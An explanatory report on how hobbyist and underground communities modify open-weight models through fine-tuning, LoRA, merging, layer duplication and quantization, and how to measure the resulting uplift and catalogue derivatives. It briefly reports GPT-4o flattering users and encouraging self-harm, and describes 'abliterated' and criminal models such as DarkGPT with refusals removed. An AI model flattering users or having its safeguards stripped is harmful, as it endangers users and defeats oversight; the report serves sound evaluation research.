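# Measuring capability gains made in hobbyist and underground AI model communities

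## What these communities make and how they work

A large language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Its abilities depend on its weights, also called parameters, which are millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts in small steps as the model processes a very large amount of text. The first round of training, by far the most expensive, produces a base model. The developer then usually trains the base model further to answer questions, follow instructions and refuse some requests. Image generators also have weights, and much of what follows applies to them too.

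Some developers keep a model's weights, its trained parameters, on their own servers and sell access, while others publish them. Anyone can download, run and alter a model with published weights, called an open-weight model. Meta's Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters, for example, is an ordinary download of about 15 gibibytes. Someone who has the weights can continue training from where the developer stopped, so a person with one graphics card can change a model that only a large organisation could have trained. The training data and training code mostly stay private, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI. Outsiders therefore cannot recreate such a model from scratch.

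It is also impossible to recall weights after release, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* states without qualification. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which runs on servers it controls. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the old version. It cannot do the same with its open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which people download from one hosting site more than three million times a month, because existing copies would keep working even if OpenAI withdrew the file.

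A derivative is any model or adapter made from another model's published weights, and the model it comes from directly is its parent. Derivatives can have derivatives of their own. For example, a group of students called The NPCs retrained Google's Gemma 3n to speak as video game characters. They published the result, *Gemma3NPC*, along with compressed copies that a game can run on a player's own computer. A base model and all its direct and indirect derivatives form a model tree.

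### Changing the weights

Gemma3NPC is a fine-tune, which means it was made by training an existing model further on new data. The maker collects examples of the desired behaviour, measures how far the model's predictions are from them, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Fine-tuning can happen in stages. In *Minueza-3-95M-RP*, Felladrin trained a very small base model (94.7 million parameters) first on role-play transcripts and fiction, then on conversations that open with a character description. Felladrin presents it as a demonstration rather than a competitor to the much larger models that role-players normally use.

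Adjusting every weight takes far more memory than running the model, because the training program keeps several extra numbers for each weight it changes. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids most of that cost. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), a team at Microsoft, introduced it in *LoRA*. A model's layers consist largely of weight matrices. LoRA leaves such a matrix, $W_0$, as it is and learns a correction to it, the product of two thin matrices:

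$$W = W_0 + BA$$

If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns. The maker chooses a small value for $r$, which is called the rank. $B$ starts as all zeros, so the adapted model behaves exactly like its parent before training.

A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16,777,216 entries. At rank 16, $A$ and $B$ have 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 entries each, so there are 131,072 numbers to train, 128 times fewer than in the full matrix. The method relies on the assumption that the change needed for a new task is much simpler than the matrix itself. On the tasks that Hu and colleagues tried with GPT-3, a rank of one or two was often enough. Each adapted version of GPT-3 took them 35 megabytes to store, while a full copy takes 350 gigabytes. A LoRA adapter is therefore a small file that is easy to share but useless without its base model. Its maker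 can also permanently add $BA$ to $W_0$, which produces an ordinary full-size model.

A merge combines the weights or layers of two or more models, usually without training. The simplest recipe averages the parents' weights, so 0.30 in one parent and 0.50 in the other become 0.40. Plain averaging works well only when the parents descend from the same base model, because otherwise weights at the same position in the two files may do different jobs. Goddard, Siriwardhana and colleagues (2024), in *Arcee's MergeKit*, describe the tool that many hobbyists use for merging. It reads a short text file naming the parents and the recipe, and it runs on a laptop without a graphics card. In one demonstration they merged the chat version of Llama 2 with Meditron, a version of Llama 2 with extra training on medical texts. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, the chat model scored 35.9 per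 cent, Meditron 38.4 and one of the merges 39.2. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the same three scored 46.4, 33.1 and 48.0. On each test, a different merge of the same pair scored below the better parent.

MergeKit can also stack blocks of layers from several models into a single deeper model. Hobbyists call this "FrankenMerging", and the popular Goliath-120b was made this way.

Layer duplication needs only one parent model. Text passes through a model's layers in order, each working on the output of the one before, and the maker sends it through some of them twice. The developer dnhkng, who explains the method in *LLM Neuroanatomy II* (2026), used two RTX 4090 gaming cards to find which layers of Alibaba's Qwen2-72B to repeat. The resulting model repeated seven middle layers, with no weights changed, and took first place on a public leaderboard in 2024. The added layers increase the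 computation needed for every word.

Quantization stores a model's weights at lower numerical precision so that the model can run on cheaper hardware. Published weights commonly take 16 bits each. One 4-bit format divides them into blocks of 32 and stores a scale $s$ for each block and a whole number $q$ from −8 to 7 for each weight. The program that runs the model uses $s \times q$ in place of the original weight. With a scale of 0.02, a weight of 0.093 is stored as 5 and used as 0.100.

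These small errors reduce performance surprisingly little. Kurt (2026), in *Which Quantization Should I Use?*, compressed Llama 3.1 8B with llama.cpp, a community-built program for running models on ordinary computers. Compressing the model to 4 bits reduced its size from 15.0 to about 4.6 gibibytes and its average score on five benchmarks from 69.47 to 69.15. The most heavily compressed 3-bit format saved only about one gibibyte more and lowered the average to 65.49, with the largest drop, about nine points, in school mathematics. The memory saving is much the same on newer models. *Evaluating the Applicability of LLM Inference Optimizations on Apple Silicon* (2026) reports a 69 per cent reduction at 4 bits for LFM2.5, another model with about eight billion parameters.

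### Changing what surrounds the weights

Some products leave the model's weights unchanged. At each step a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next, and a sampling method picks one. *Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024) presents a method called min-p, which discards every token whose probability is below a set fraction of the most likely token's. In a fantasy story where the most likely next word had a probability of 70.3 per cent, a fraction of 0.05 puts the cut-off at 3.5 per cent, and four words remain. In a sentence about rainbows where "light" had 98.3 per cent, only "light" remains. Several of the most widely used programs for running models adopted min-p. However, *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (2025) re-analysed the evidence and found that it did not support the claim that min-p is better than older methods,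 so wide adoption is poor evidence of a gain.

Other people write programs that give a model tools, a memory, or a loop in which it acts, checks the result and acts again. Felladrin's page, for example, has the commands for running that tiny role-play model inside OpenClaw, software that lets a model carry out tasks on a computer. Such programs can add abilities that a test of the model alone would never show.

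### The people and the places

Many hobbyists work at home on graphics cards made for games. The NPCs end their page with condolences to a 4070, an Nvidia gaming card. Memory is the usual limit. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) covers Hugging Face discussions in which one member could run a model of 30 billion parameters but not one of 65 billion, and members shared their own quantized copies. Talk of fine-tuning there centred on small models, and evaluators can expect most hobbyist work to do the same.

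These communities' interests differ from a laboratory's. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026) sorts the posts on r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run models on their own machines, by topic and counts 367 on translation and 363 on models for story-writing and role-play, compared with 104 on leaderboards of open models. Art communities train image models and adapters to reproduce a style or a character.

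Hobbyists work alongside academic groups and small companies such as Arcee, which makes MergeKit, and the three overlap. Nguyen and colleagues, for example, came from a research non-profit, a start-up and New York University, and two of the six had no affiliation.

Criminals also take part. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) names WormGPT and FraudGPT, which sellers advertised for phishing and writing malicious software. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), which draws on 16,106 listings from three underground forums, records members teaching each other to build their own services from downloadable models, which gives buyers a free alternative. One member posted DarkGPT, a script that runs on any of several fine-tuned models from which other people had already removed the refusals.

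DarkGPT fits a pattern that Tse and colleagues describe. They sort the people who might misuse a model into ordinary users, skilled programmers with a single machine, professional teams, and groups with resources like those of the model's developer. Skill matters less than this ranking suggests, for harmless improvements as well as harmful ones, because only one person has to do the difficult part and everyone else can download the result.

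Most of these files are on Hugging Face, a site that hosts more than two million public models, each with a description, a download count and a discussion board. In its spring review of open-source AI, Hugging Face (2026) reports that unaffiliated developers accounted for 17 per cent of downloads before 2022 and 39 per cent in 2025, and that individuals and small groups specialise in compressing, adapting and redistributing other people's models. Civitai is a similar site for image models, and *Semantic-guided LoRA Parameters Generation* (2025) names both sites as public sources of ready-made LoRA adapters. The code is kept on GitHub. Community members talk on Reddit and on Discord, a chat service whose groups outsiders often cannot search, while criminal sellers keep to closed forums.

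A single project is often spread across several of these places. For example, the layer-duplication models are on Hugging Face, the search code is on GitHub, and the reasoning is on a personal blog. Kurt points out that llama.cpp's compression formats were developed through GitHub discussions and code contributions, without formal papers, and that advice on choosing between them is mostly anecdotal.

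### How a benchmark works

Makers and laboratories usually back a claim of improvement with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks and a rule for scoring the answers. GSM8K contains school math word problems, MMLU has multiple-choice questions on many subjects, and IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions. To score a model on GSM8K, a tester puts each problem into a standard prompt, often after a few solved examples, and has the model write out a solution. A script then extracts the final number and compares it with the answer key, and the score is the percentage of problems answered correctly. Kurt's 69.47 for Llama 3.1 8B is the simple average of five benchmark scores, which range from 54.79 on a test of truthfulness to 78.93 on IFEval.

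The prompts, tools, settings and scoring code make up the harness, which can change a score substantially. One setting, temperature, makes unlikely words more or less probable. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues using an older sampling method, the same Mistral 7B weights solved 36 per cent of GSM8K at a temperature of 0.7, 28 per cent at 1.0 and under 1 per cent at 1.5. Comparing a derivative's score with its parent's therefore means little if the two scores come from different harnesses.

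### After the release

Laboratories test a model around the time they release it, and they rarely report testing what it could do after others modify it. As far as Casper and colleagues know, gpt-oss is the only leading open-weight model whose developer reported retraining it for harmful uses before release to see how capable it became. Even such a test covers only the changes the developer thought of and could make at the time.

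People keep modifying open models for years. Hugging Face puts the average engagement with an open model at about six weeks, but the files remain available, so people can apply later techniques to earlier models. In *Controlling the Diversity-Quality Trade-Off of LLMs by Merging Models* (2026), researchers stack layers from the base and chat versions of Llama 2, which Meta published in 2023.

Nobody has a clear duty to test the models these communities make. Tse and colleagues write that a developer cannot see how people use or adapt downloaded weights, and that methods for monitoring them remain underdeveloped. The law seldom requires the person who modified a model to test it. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on the EU's AI Act, a person who modifies a general-purpose model takes on a provider's obligations only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation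 used to train the original. Training a LoRA adapter on a gaming card uses far less than that, and a merge involves no training at all. The Commission's reading is not legally binding, but it bases its enforcement on it.

Hosting sites do not fill the gap either. Casper and colleagues observe that these sites struggle even to find models that break their own content rules, and that the infrastructure for testing thousands of derivatives does not yet exist. A derivative can stay online for months with no scores except those its maker reports.

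## Deciding what counts as a capability gain

People who post a derivative usually describe it as better than its parent. They may mean that it scores higher at the same running cost, that it reliably shows an ability the parent rarely showed, that it answers requests the parent refused, or that it does the same work on cheaper hardware. A derivative can show a large gain of one kind and none of the others, so each kind needs its own measure.

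### Four kinds of gain

Most people take a capability gain to mean a higher score at the same running cost. Kahana, Horwitz and Hoshen (2026), in *Discovering Hidden Gems in Model Repositories*, tested more than 2,000 derivatives from four model trees. They compared models only within a tree, where fine-tunes are the same size and so cost the same to run per token. In the tree of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B, the best popular version solved 83.5 per cent of a sample of GSM8K, a school maths test, while a rarely downloaded fine-tune solved 89.0 per cent.

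Other gains come from drawing out something the parent could already do. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) describes a case in which researchers put a few worked solutions into the prompt of Google's PaLM, so that it wrote out its reasoning before answering. On GSM8K, this improved the 62-billion-parameter version by more than moving to the 540-billion-parameter version did. The researchers hadn't changed any weights, so the ability was already there. To measure a gain like this, an evaluator has to know how well the parent does with good prompting as well as with the default prompt.

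Greater willingness to answer is a change in behaviour, as in the models that DarkGPT runs on, which have had their refusals removed. The compliance rate measures this willingness as the share of requests that a model answers instead of refusing, but it does not measure the quality of the answers.

A model adapted to run on cheaper hardware scores roughly the same as before, as with Kurt's 4-bit copy of Llama 3.1 8B, so the right measure of this gain is the memory, time or money needed to reach a stated score. Many people want such models. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) found in *Economies of Open Intelligence* that quantized models rose from 3.8 per cent of downloads in 2024 to 12.2 per cent in 2025, in a sample of the most popular models on Hugging Face.

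Some models are hard to classify. The best model for Python programming that Kahana and colleagues found in the Qwen2.5-7B tree is a version of Alibaba's coding model with "abliterated" in its name, the hobbyists' word for a model whose refusals have been removed. It solved 82.1 per cent of a set of short programming tasks, compared with 80.9 per cent for the best popular version, a difference of about six tasks in 500. It may be slightly better at programming, or it may attempt tasks that the other model declined.

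Counting refusals would show whether a derivative model scores higher than its parent because it is more capable or because it refuses less. Suppose the parent refuses 20 of 100 questions and gets 60 of the other 80 right, while the derivative refuses none and gets 75 right. The derivative scores 15 points higher. But if it also gets 60 right among the 80 questions the parent attempted, the whole gain comes from answering the 20 questions the parent refused.

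### New abilities and hidden ones

It is harder to tell whether training created an ability or brought out one the model already had. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) calls an ability latent if prompting or steering (adjusting the model's internal activity while it runs) brings it out, and absent if the model needs training to acquire it. In *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, Li and Liu (2026) instead ask what the parent model could produce within a realistic budget of attempts, search and computation. Training that makes such behaviour more frequent is elicitation, and training that brings new behaviour within that budget is creation.

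The two definitions can disagree about an answer that the parent gives only rarely. Suppose it solves a problem in 5 per cent of attempts. The chance of at least one correct answer in 32 attempts is

$$1 - 0.95^{32} \approx 0.81$$

If a parent model solves a problem in 5 per cent of attempts and its derivative solves it in 80 per cent, the gain is 75 points when each model gets one try. With 32 tries each, the parent succeeds at least once about 81 per cent of the time and the derivative almost always does, so the gain is only 19 points. Most of the apparent new ability was already in the parent at low probability.

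Researchers disagree about how often this happens. Fetanat (2026) describes both sides in *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?*. Yue and colleagues found that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, makes the model's first try more likely to be correct, but that the parent model can solve more problems when both get many tries. Liu and colleagues found that models trained for longer solved some problems that the parent never solved in the number of tries tested.

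The base model strongly affects which problems improve with further training. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (Duan, 2026) compared eighteen training runs on two small maths models. Independent runs from the same base model largely improved the same rarely solved problems, but the correlation between the two base models was only 0.25. The pattern of improvement therefore depended more on the base model than on the problems.

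*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) gives a formal framework for separating teaching from elicitation. Routine work only requires giving the parent and derivative models the same number of attempts and reporting the gain both at one attempt and at many. This works only for free-response questions, because random guessing over 32 attempts would almost always find the right answer to a question with four options.

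### Uplift

Uplift is the derivative's score minus its parent's score on the same test under the same conditions:

$$U = S(D; Q, H, L, c) - S(P; Q, H, L, c)$$

$S$ is the score, $D$ is the derivative model and $P$ is its parent. Both runs must use the same questions $Q$, harness $H$, answer length limit $L$ and inference compute per question $c$.

The first decision is which parent model to compare against. Kahana and colleagues measure gain against the best of the most-downloaded versions in a model tree, which is often not the model the maker started from. The best Qwen2.5-7B coding models in their study descend from Alibaba's own coding model, so part of their lead over a general-purpose version comes from Alibaba's work. A merge has several parents, and the fair comparison is with the best one. Goddard and colleagues' medical merge scored 3.3 points higher on the licensing exam than its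 chat-model parent, but only 0.8 points higher than its other parent, Meditron.

A fixed harness can still allow different prompts for different models, because some do better with their own system prompt and others without one. Kahana and colleagues ran each model both ways and kept the better score, which is acceptable as long as the parent model gets the same treatment.

A test harness can also understate the parent model's ability. Fetanat trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on maths and found gains of 28 to 33 points with each of five scoring methods. But the parent scored only 61 to 65 per cent before training, with 32 attempts per problem. GSM8K supplied 1,319 of the 1,819 problems, and Kahana and colleagues measured the best popular version of Qwen2.5-7B at 89.7 per cent on their GSM8K sample in a single attempt. At that rate, a model would score 65 per cent overall without solving any of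 the 500 competition problems. Something in the set-up probably held the parent back, and if so, part of the gain came from the model learning to suit the set-up. Comparing the five scoring methods cannot reveal this, because they all graded the same answers.

Answer length needs a limit because a model that writes more before answering often scores higher and always costs more to run. Kahana and colleagues cut off maths and programming answers at 512 tokens. A tight limit keeps costs equal but penalises models that reason at length, so it is worth repeating the test with a generous limit and reporting the tokens used.

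Inference compute includes every other source of added computation, such as repeated layers, several attempts, or a program that calls the model many times. If a derivative uses three times as much compute per question, the parent should get the same amount, for instance by answering three times and submitting the most common answer. Any lead the derivative still has is uplift at equal compute.

### Compute-equivalent gain

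Five points on a maths test and five points on a knowledge test are not the same amount of progress. Davidson and colleagues proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain: the factor by which training compute would have to grow to give the same improvement as a technique. It takes four steps:

1. Measure the score $p$ of a model trained with an amount of compute $C$, without the technique.
2. Measure the score $p^*$ of the same model with the technique.
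3. Estimate the compute $C'$ that a model without the technique would need to reach $p^*$.
4. Divide $C'$ by $C$.

The third step is the difficult one, because nobody will train a new base model to find out. Davidson and colleagues mostly looked for cases where a small model with the technique beat a larger one without it. In one case, a 6-billion-parameter model wrote 100 solutions to each maths problem, and a second model, trained to recognise correct solutions, chose among them. The pair beat a 175-billion-parameter model that had taken about 26 times as much compute to train, so the gain was a factor of more than 26.

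They sorted techniques into five types. The table gives one example of each. It lists any extra training compute as a share of the original, and the compute needed to run the model as a multiple of the usual amount.

| Type | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Teaching a model to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | Over 20 on facts, maths and dates | About 0.1% | 1 |
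| Prompting | Worked reasoning in the prompt | About 9 on school maths | None | Up to 10 |
| Scaffolding (a program that directs the model's work) | An agent that writes, tests and revises code | Over 10 on a programming test | None | About 80 |
| Solution choice | Picking the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on maths | About 0.05% | 200 |
| Data | Training a small model on a larger model's explanations | About 10 on a range of tests | About 2.5% | 1 |

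Most of the surveyed techniques matched the gain from a more than fivefold increase in training compute, and some matched a more than twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original training, so expressing gains as equivalent increases in training compute suits the cheap changes that communities make.

The figures are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and took their scores from other people's papers, whose authors had reasons to choose favorable tests. Where a benchmark allowed several comparisons, they generally kept the highest. The largest PaLM model had also been trained on too little data for its size, which made extra compute look less useful than it was. When they repeated the estimate for reasoning prompts with a different family of models, the gain fell from about 9 to between 1.2 and 2 on seven benchmarks. On an eighth,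 the estimate was meaningless because the larger model did worse than the smaller one.

Most of the techniques in the survey came from company laboratories and universities, so the fivefold figure doesn't describe hobbyists either. The survey includes AutoGPT, an agent program that topped GitHub's list of trending projects in April 2023, but gives no estimate for it.

Three later estimates don't separate out community work either. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* puts the gain from turning an ordinary model into a reasoning model at about tenfold, with a range from 1 to 100. In Anthropic's Claude models, about half of the gain came from the training and half from longer answers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites an informal estimate by Anthropic that improvements after the first round of training are worth a further threefold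 each year. *Forecasting future gains due to post training enhancements*, a follow-up to the 2023 survey, warns that it contains a lot of guesswork.

Multiplying the separate gains from several techniques usually gives the wrong figure for their combined gain, so a derivative that combines a fine-tune, a merge and a better prompt needs a test of its own. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested improvements to the way developers train base models. The separate gains multiplied to a factor of 21.7, but a model with all the improvements gained only a factor of 7.9. They also found that some gains grow with the amount of compute, so a figure from a very large model may not hold for the small ones that most hobbyists use.

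### Turning points into compute

If each tenfold increase in training compute adds $g$ points to a benchmark score, then an uplift of $U$ points converts as

$$\text{compute-equivalent gain} = 10^{U/g}$$

With $g = 10$, a 5-point uplift is worth $10^{0.5}$, or about 3.2 times the compute.

The same reasoning gives a rough figure for a real derivative. In tests by Kahana and colleagues, the best popular versions of Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B scored 83.5 and 89.7 on GSM8K. The larger model scored 6.2 points higher and, if Alibaba trained both sizes on the same amount of text, took about 7/3 times the compute. The little-known 3B fine-tune gained 5.5 points, equivalent to $(7/3)^{5.5/6.2}$, or about 2.1 times the compute. Two models are weak evidence for a trend, but none of the published estimates compares a community derivative with its own family, as this one does.

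A straight line fails near the top of a benchmark, where scores flatten out. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, therefore fit an S-shaped curve to scores, and so does Epoch AI. A simple curve of this kind is

$$S = \frac{100}{1 + e^{-0.4(x - x_0)}}$$

where $x$ is the base-10 logarithm of training compute and $x_0$ is the point at which the model scores 50. Around that point, tenfold compute adds about 10 points, as before. Going from 50 to 55 is again worth about 3.2 times the compute. Going from 90 to 95 is worth about 74 times.

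Small errors in the score grow in the same way. In Fetanat's programming tests, both language models grading the answers scored the parent above 95 per cent, leaving less than 5 points to gain. Two training runs that differed only in random seed gained 0.48 and 1.43 points according to one of the graders. On the curve above, those gains correspond to about 2 times and nearly 10 times the compute. A compute-equivalent gain measured on a nearly solved benchmark is therefore nearly useless, and fixing this requires a harder test.

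The compute equivalent of an improvement also varies by task. Teaching a model to use tools was equivalent to a more than twentyfold increase in compute on some tests, but to no increase on translation. Using a straight-line fit, Davidson and colleagues estimated that further training on scientific papers was equivalent to 1,700 times the compute on competition maths and 5 times on school maths, and they called some of their estimates from this method implausibly high. A huge figure may only mean that extra compute does little for that task. Evaluators should give the gain in points beside every compute equivalent and report each task separately.

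Converting a gain into an equivalent amount of training compute makes sense only for higher scores and for abilities elicited from the parent model. More training compute does not make a model less likely to refuse or allow it to fit on a smaller machine.

### Deciding whose work to count

The best derivatives that Kahana and colleagues found came from accounts ranging from private individuals to Nvidia, the chip company. Measuring the community's gains requires a rule for which accounts belong to it, and the rule affects the result. Longpre and colleagues sort the makers of models on Hugging Face into five groups. In 2025 companies had 37.0 per cent of downloads, volunteer communities 9.6, universities 9.2, non-profits 5.4 and individual users the rest. The community's share is 48.3 per cent if it includes only individual users and volunteer communities, and 62.9 per cent if it includes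 everyone except companies. These are shares of downloads, which include base models, but a count of gains would require the same choice.

The simplest rule is that a derivative does not count as community work if the organisation that made it also trains base models, even when the derivative is built on someone else's model. This excludes Nvidia, which trains its own Nemotron models, and the few university groups that have trained base models. Other university groups count. A start-up counts until it publishes its own base model, so the evaluator has to classify each derivative by its release date.

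The rule suits a study of what people can do without a laboratory's resources. Someone who wants to know how capable a published model could become, no matter who modifies it, should include Nvidia's work as well, since anyone can download it. Researchers can calculate both totals if they record the type of maker for every derivative.

The account that uploads a model may not be the one that improved it. The abliterated coding model from the Qwen2.5-7B tree is listed under mlx-community, a group that Longpre and colleagues describe as repackaging models for more efficient use. *The ATOM Report* (2026), a study of open language models, excludes repackaged copies in the GGUF and MLX formats from its count of derivatives. This avoids counting one fine-tune many times, but it could also exclude a strong model if the evaluator has tested only the copy. It is better to trace the copy to its source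 and count the gain once, at the source. The copy itself counts as a gain only if it lets the model run on cheaper hardware.

When one model is built from another, evaluators also have to decide how to divide credit between their makers. Longpre and colleagues note that a download of an adapted model can count for the adapter or for the maker of the base model, and they treat both choices as valid. Measuring uplift avoids the problem if evaluators compare every model with its direct parent, because each maker then gets credit only for the improvement over that parent.

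A benchmark score does not show where a model's training data came from. Two of the best Mistral 7B derivatives have Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini in their names, which suggests that their maker trained them on those models' answers. They beat the popular versions by 11.8 points on programming and 14.0 overall, and Anthropic and OpenAI probably deserve some of the credit. Such a derivative still counts as community work, but the record should name the teacher model, because such progress depends on laboratories continuing to release better models.

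Evaluators have to settle all of this before they look at the scores. The best maths model in the Llama 3.1 8B tree is Nvidia's, so an evaluator who chose the rule afterwards could raise or lower the community's record by deciding whether Nvidia counts as part of the community.

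## Building a catalogue of models and techniques

Once an evaluator has decided what counts as a gain and whose work to include, they need to list the derivatives that exist. Nobody has a complete list, and there are too many models to catalogue by reading pages by hand. According to theCUBE Research's *State of Open Models in 2026*, Hugging Face grew from 2.43 million public models to 2.96 million between January and August 2026, a net gain of about 2,500 a day. In practice, a catalogue starts as a bulk download from Hugging Face. Past download counts, most image models, code, and techniques that never became a model file have to come from other sources.

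### The Hugging Face interface

Hugging Face has a free API that provides a short structured record for every public model. Each record gives the model's name, account, creation date, downloads, likes, intended task and software library, along with tags for details such as licence and language.

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected these records for 1.86 million models. The interface returns at most 1,000 models per list, so they requested one list after another, which takes about 1,900 requests. They then requested each model's card, a description written by its maker, one at a time. At one request a second, the cards alone would take about three weeks. The full dataset is about 10 gigabytes, or 500 megabytes without the cards. Laufer and colleagues have published it, so an evaluator can start from their copy and collect only newer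 models.

The most useful tags identify a model's parent. A fine-tune's tag begins with "base_model:finetune:" followed by the parent's name, and the site also labels adapters, merges and quantizations. To rebuild a model tree, a program looks up every model tagged with the base model as its parent, then repeats the search for each model it finds until there are no more. Stopping after the first step misses most of the tree. For example, IBM's Granite 3.1 had 146 derivatives in Laufer and colleagues' snapshot, but only 18 came directly from IBM's model (five fine-tunes and 13 quantizations). The other 128 descended from two of those fine-tunes, and the tree ran to five generations.

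Much of the record contains only what the model's maker chose to enter. About a third of the models had no card, and half of the cards had fewer than about 240 words. Derivative models also tend to have shorter cards than their parents, with more template text, so evaluators of community work have the least documentation for the models where they need it most. Creation dates are wrong for older models because Hugging Face began recording them on 2 March 2022 and gave every earlier model that date.

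Filling in missing fields costs money. When Longpre and colleagues studied model downloads, only 23.6 per cent of models had a usable record of their size. They estimated other models' sizes from their files, which raised coverage to 98 per cent. To record lineage, training method and data sources, they paid trained annotators 25 dollars an hour and could afford to cover only 2,875 models.

### Download histories

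The interface gives only current download totals, so a history requires regular snapshots, whether one's own or someone else's. Longpre and colleagues had access to Hugging Face's internal logs and released weekly download counts from June 2020 to August 2025 for free. *The ATOM Report* extends this record for language models. It draws on monthly figures from Hugging Face for six large developers, starting in November 2023, and on a program that has recorded every public model's total daily since July 2025.

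Joining the two series would be a mistake because they count different things. Longpre and colleagues count at most one download per user per day. *The ATOM Report* counts every request for a model file, so a test program that fetches the same model fifty times in a day adds fifty to the total. *The ATOM Report* also removes unusual spikes from its figures up to July 2025 but not from later ones, so some of the growth after that date may come from the change in method.

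Neither series measures use. A company that downloads a model once and runs it for a year on its own servers counts once. Chinese users may get the same file from ModelScope, a rival site, and not appear at all.

### Other sources

Model-routing services come closer to measuring use. OpenRouter, the best known, passes each request to a company that runs the model the user chose, and publishes how many tokens each model handles. *The ATOM Report* uses its figures for the ten most-used open models each month. Meta's share of those tokens falls from 37.4 per cent in January 2025 to zero a year later, which means only that no Meta model reached the top ten. In February 2026, 11 per cent of new derivatives were still based on Meta's Llama models. Longpre and colleagues decided against using OpenRouter because it offers a limited choice of models to a limited set of users and favours models that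 are hard to rent elsewhere. Its data is even less suitable for measuring hobbyist work, since it excludes fine-tunes that people run on their own gaming cards.

Civitai also has a free public interface, which covers image models and adapters. Each record lists the file type, versions, download counts and a hash of each file, and example images often come with the prompts and settings that produced them. The base-model field gives only a family name, such as "SDXL 1.0", with no link to a particular parent file. This is enough to sort adapters by family, but not to reconstruct a tree showing which model each file was derived from.

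GitHub is the place to look for techniques. Its API is free, with hourly limits, and returns code, discussions, and the date and author of every change. The dates show when a method first became publicly available, which may be months before a paper describes it. GitHub rarely hosts the model weights, and its stars, like the likes on Hugging Face, don't show actual use. Each search returns at most 1,000 results, so a broad query has to be split by date.

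Forum posts explain the choices behind model files, including what people tried, what failed, and which settings they settled on. Reddit's interface returns only about 1,000 posts per list, so studies of a whole forum usually depend on archives that somebody else collected. On Discord, an evaluator has to join each group and ask permission to study it. Criminal forums require specialist access and legal advice, and a listing there is only an advertisement, so the seller may not have a model.

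### The main censuses

Laufer and colleagues mention two earlier attempts to map Hugging Face, one with 402,654 models and one with 1.1 million. The larger counts since then cover different populations:

| Census | Period | Models covered | Counting rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laufer and colleagues | One snapshot | 1.86 million | All public models, with parents taken from tags |
| Longpre and colleagues | June 2020 to August 2025 | 851,000 of 1.88 million | At least 200 downloads, one per user per day |
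| *The ATOM Report* | November 2023 to March 2026 | About 1,500 | Leading language models only, every file request |
| Hugging Face, summer 2026 | January to July 2026 | 2.96 million | All public models |
| Hugging Face, fall 2026 | To November 2026 | Over 3 million | All public models |

The 851,000 models in the study by Longpre and colleagues account for 97.6 per cent of all downloads. The total is 2.2 billion in the paper's abstract but 1.7 billion in its introduction. Much of the traffic in their data goes through people who repackage models. Among models less than a year old in August 2025, the most-downloaded account was lmstudio-community, which mostly publishes compressed copies of other developers' models for a program called LM Studio. It had 16.4 per cent of downloads, compared with 9.6 per cent for DeepSeek's own account and 4.6 per cent for Qwen's.

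*The ATOM Report* leaves out image generators, classifiers and embedding models (which turn text into numbers for a search engine), and this considerably changes the distribution of downloads by model size. According to theCUBE Research's account of the summer report, models with fewer than one billion parameters account for 83 per cent of lifetime downloads on Hugging Face as a whole, counting only models that declare a size. Among the language models in *The ATOM Report*, those with seven to nine billion parameters account for a third of downloads. An evaluator of chat or programming ability should use the *ATOM Report* population.

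The number of derivatives counted for Alibaba's Qwen family depends heavily on the definition used. In March 2026 Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 Qwen derivatives, or over 200,000 if it included every model with a Qwen tag. The summer report, as quoted by Constellation Research, gives 151,448, with 180 to 210 more appearing each day. Alibaba told Fortune (2026) in the same month that there were more than 300,000. By the end of November the count had passed 170,000, according to a Chinese news account of the fall report, 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026). The summer and fall figures are consistent, since 108 days at the stated rate would bring 151,448 to between 170,900 and 174,100, but Alibaba's figure can't belong to the same series.

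Part of the difference probably comes from indirect descent. The third-largest source of derivatives in the summer report, after Qwen and Google, is Unsloth, a community account that publishes copies of other people's models ready for fine-tuning. Someone who trains Unsloth's copy of a Qwen model may name only Unsloth as the parent, so the new model appears in a count of Qwen's whole tree but not in a count of its direct children. The whole tree is the right choice for measuring gains, provided the catalogue also records each model's direct parent, since uplift depends on that parent.

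*The ATOM Report* applies the same rule throughout, so its shares are safer to compare over time than these totals. It counts only derivatives that name one of its tracked models and have more than five downloads. Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1 per cent in January 2024 to 69 per cent in February 2026. However, June 2024 is an outlier, mostly because spam got through the filter.

### Downloads, likes and concentration

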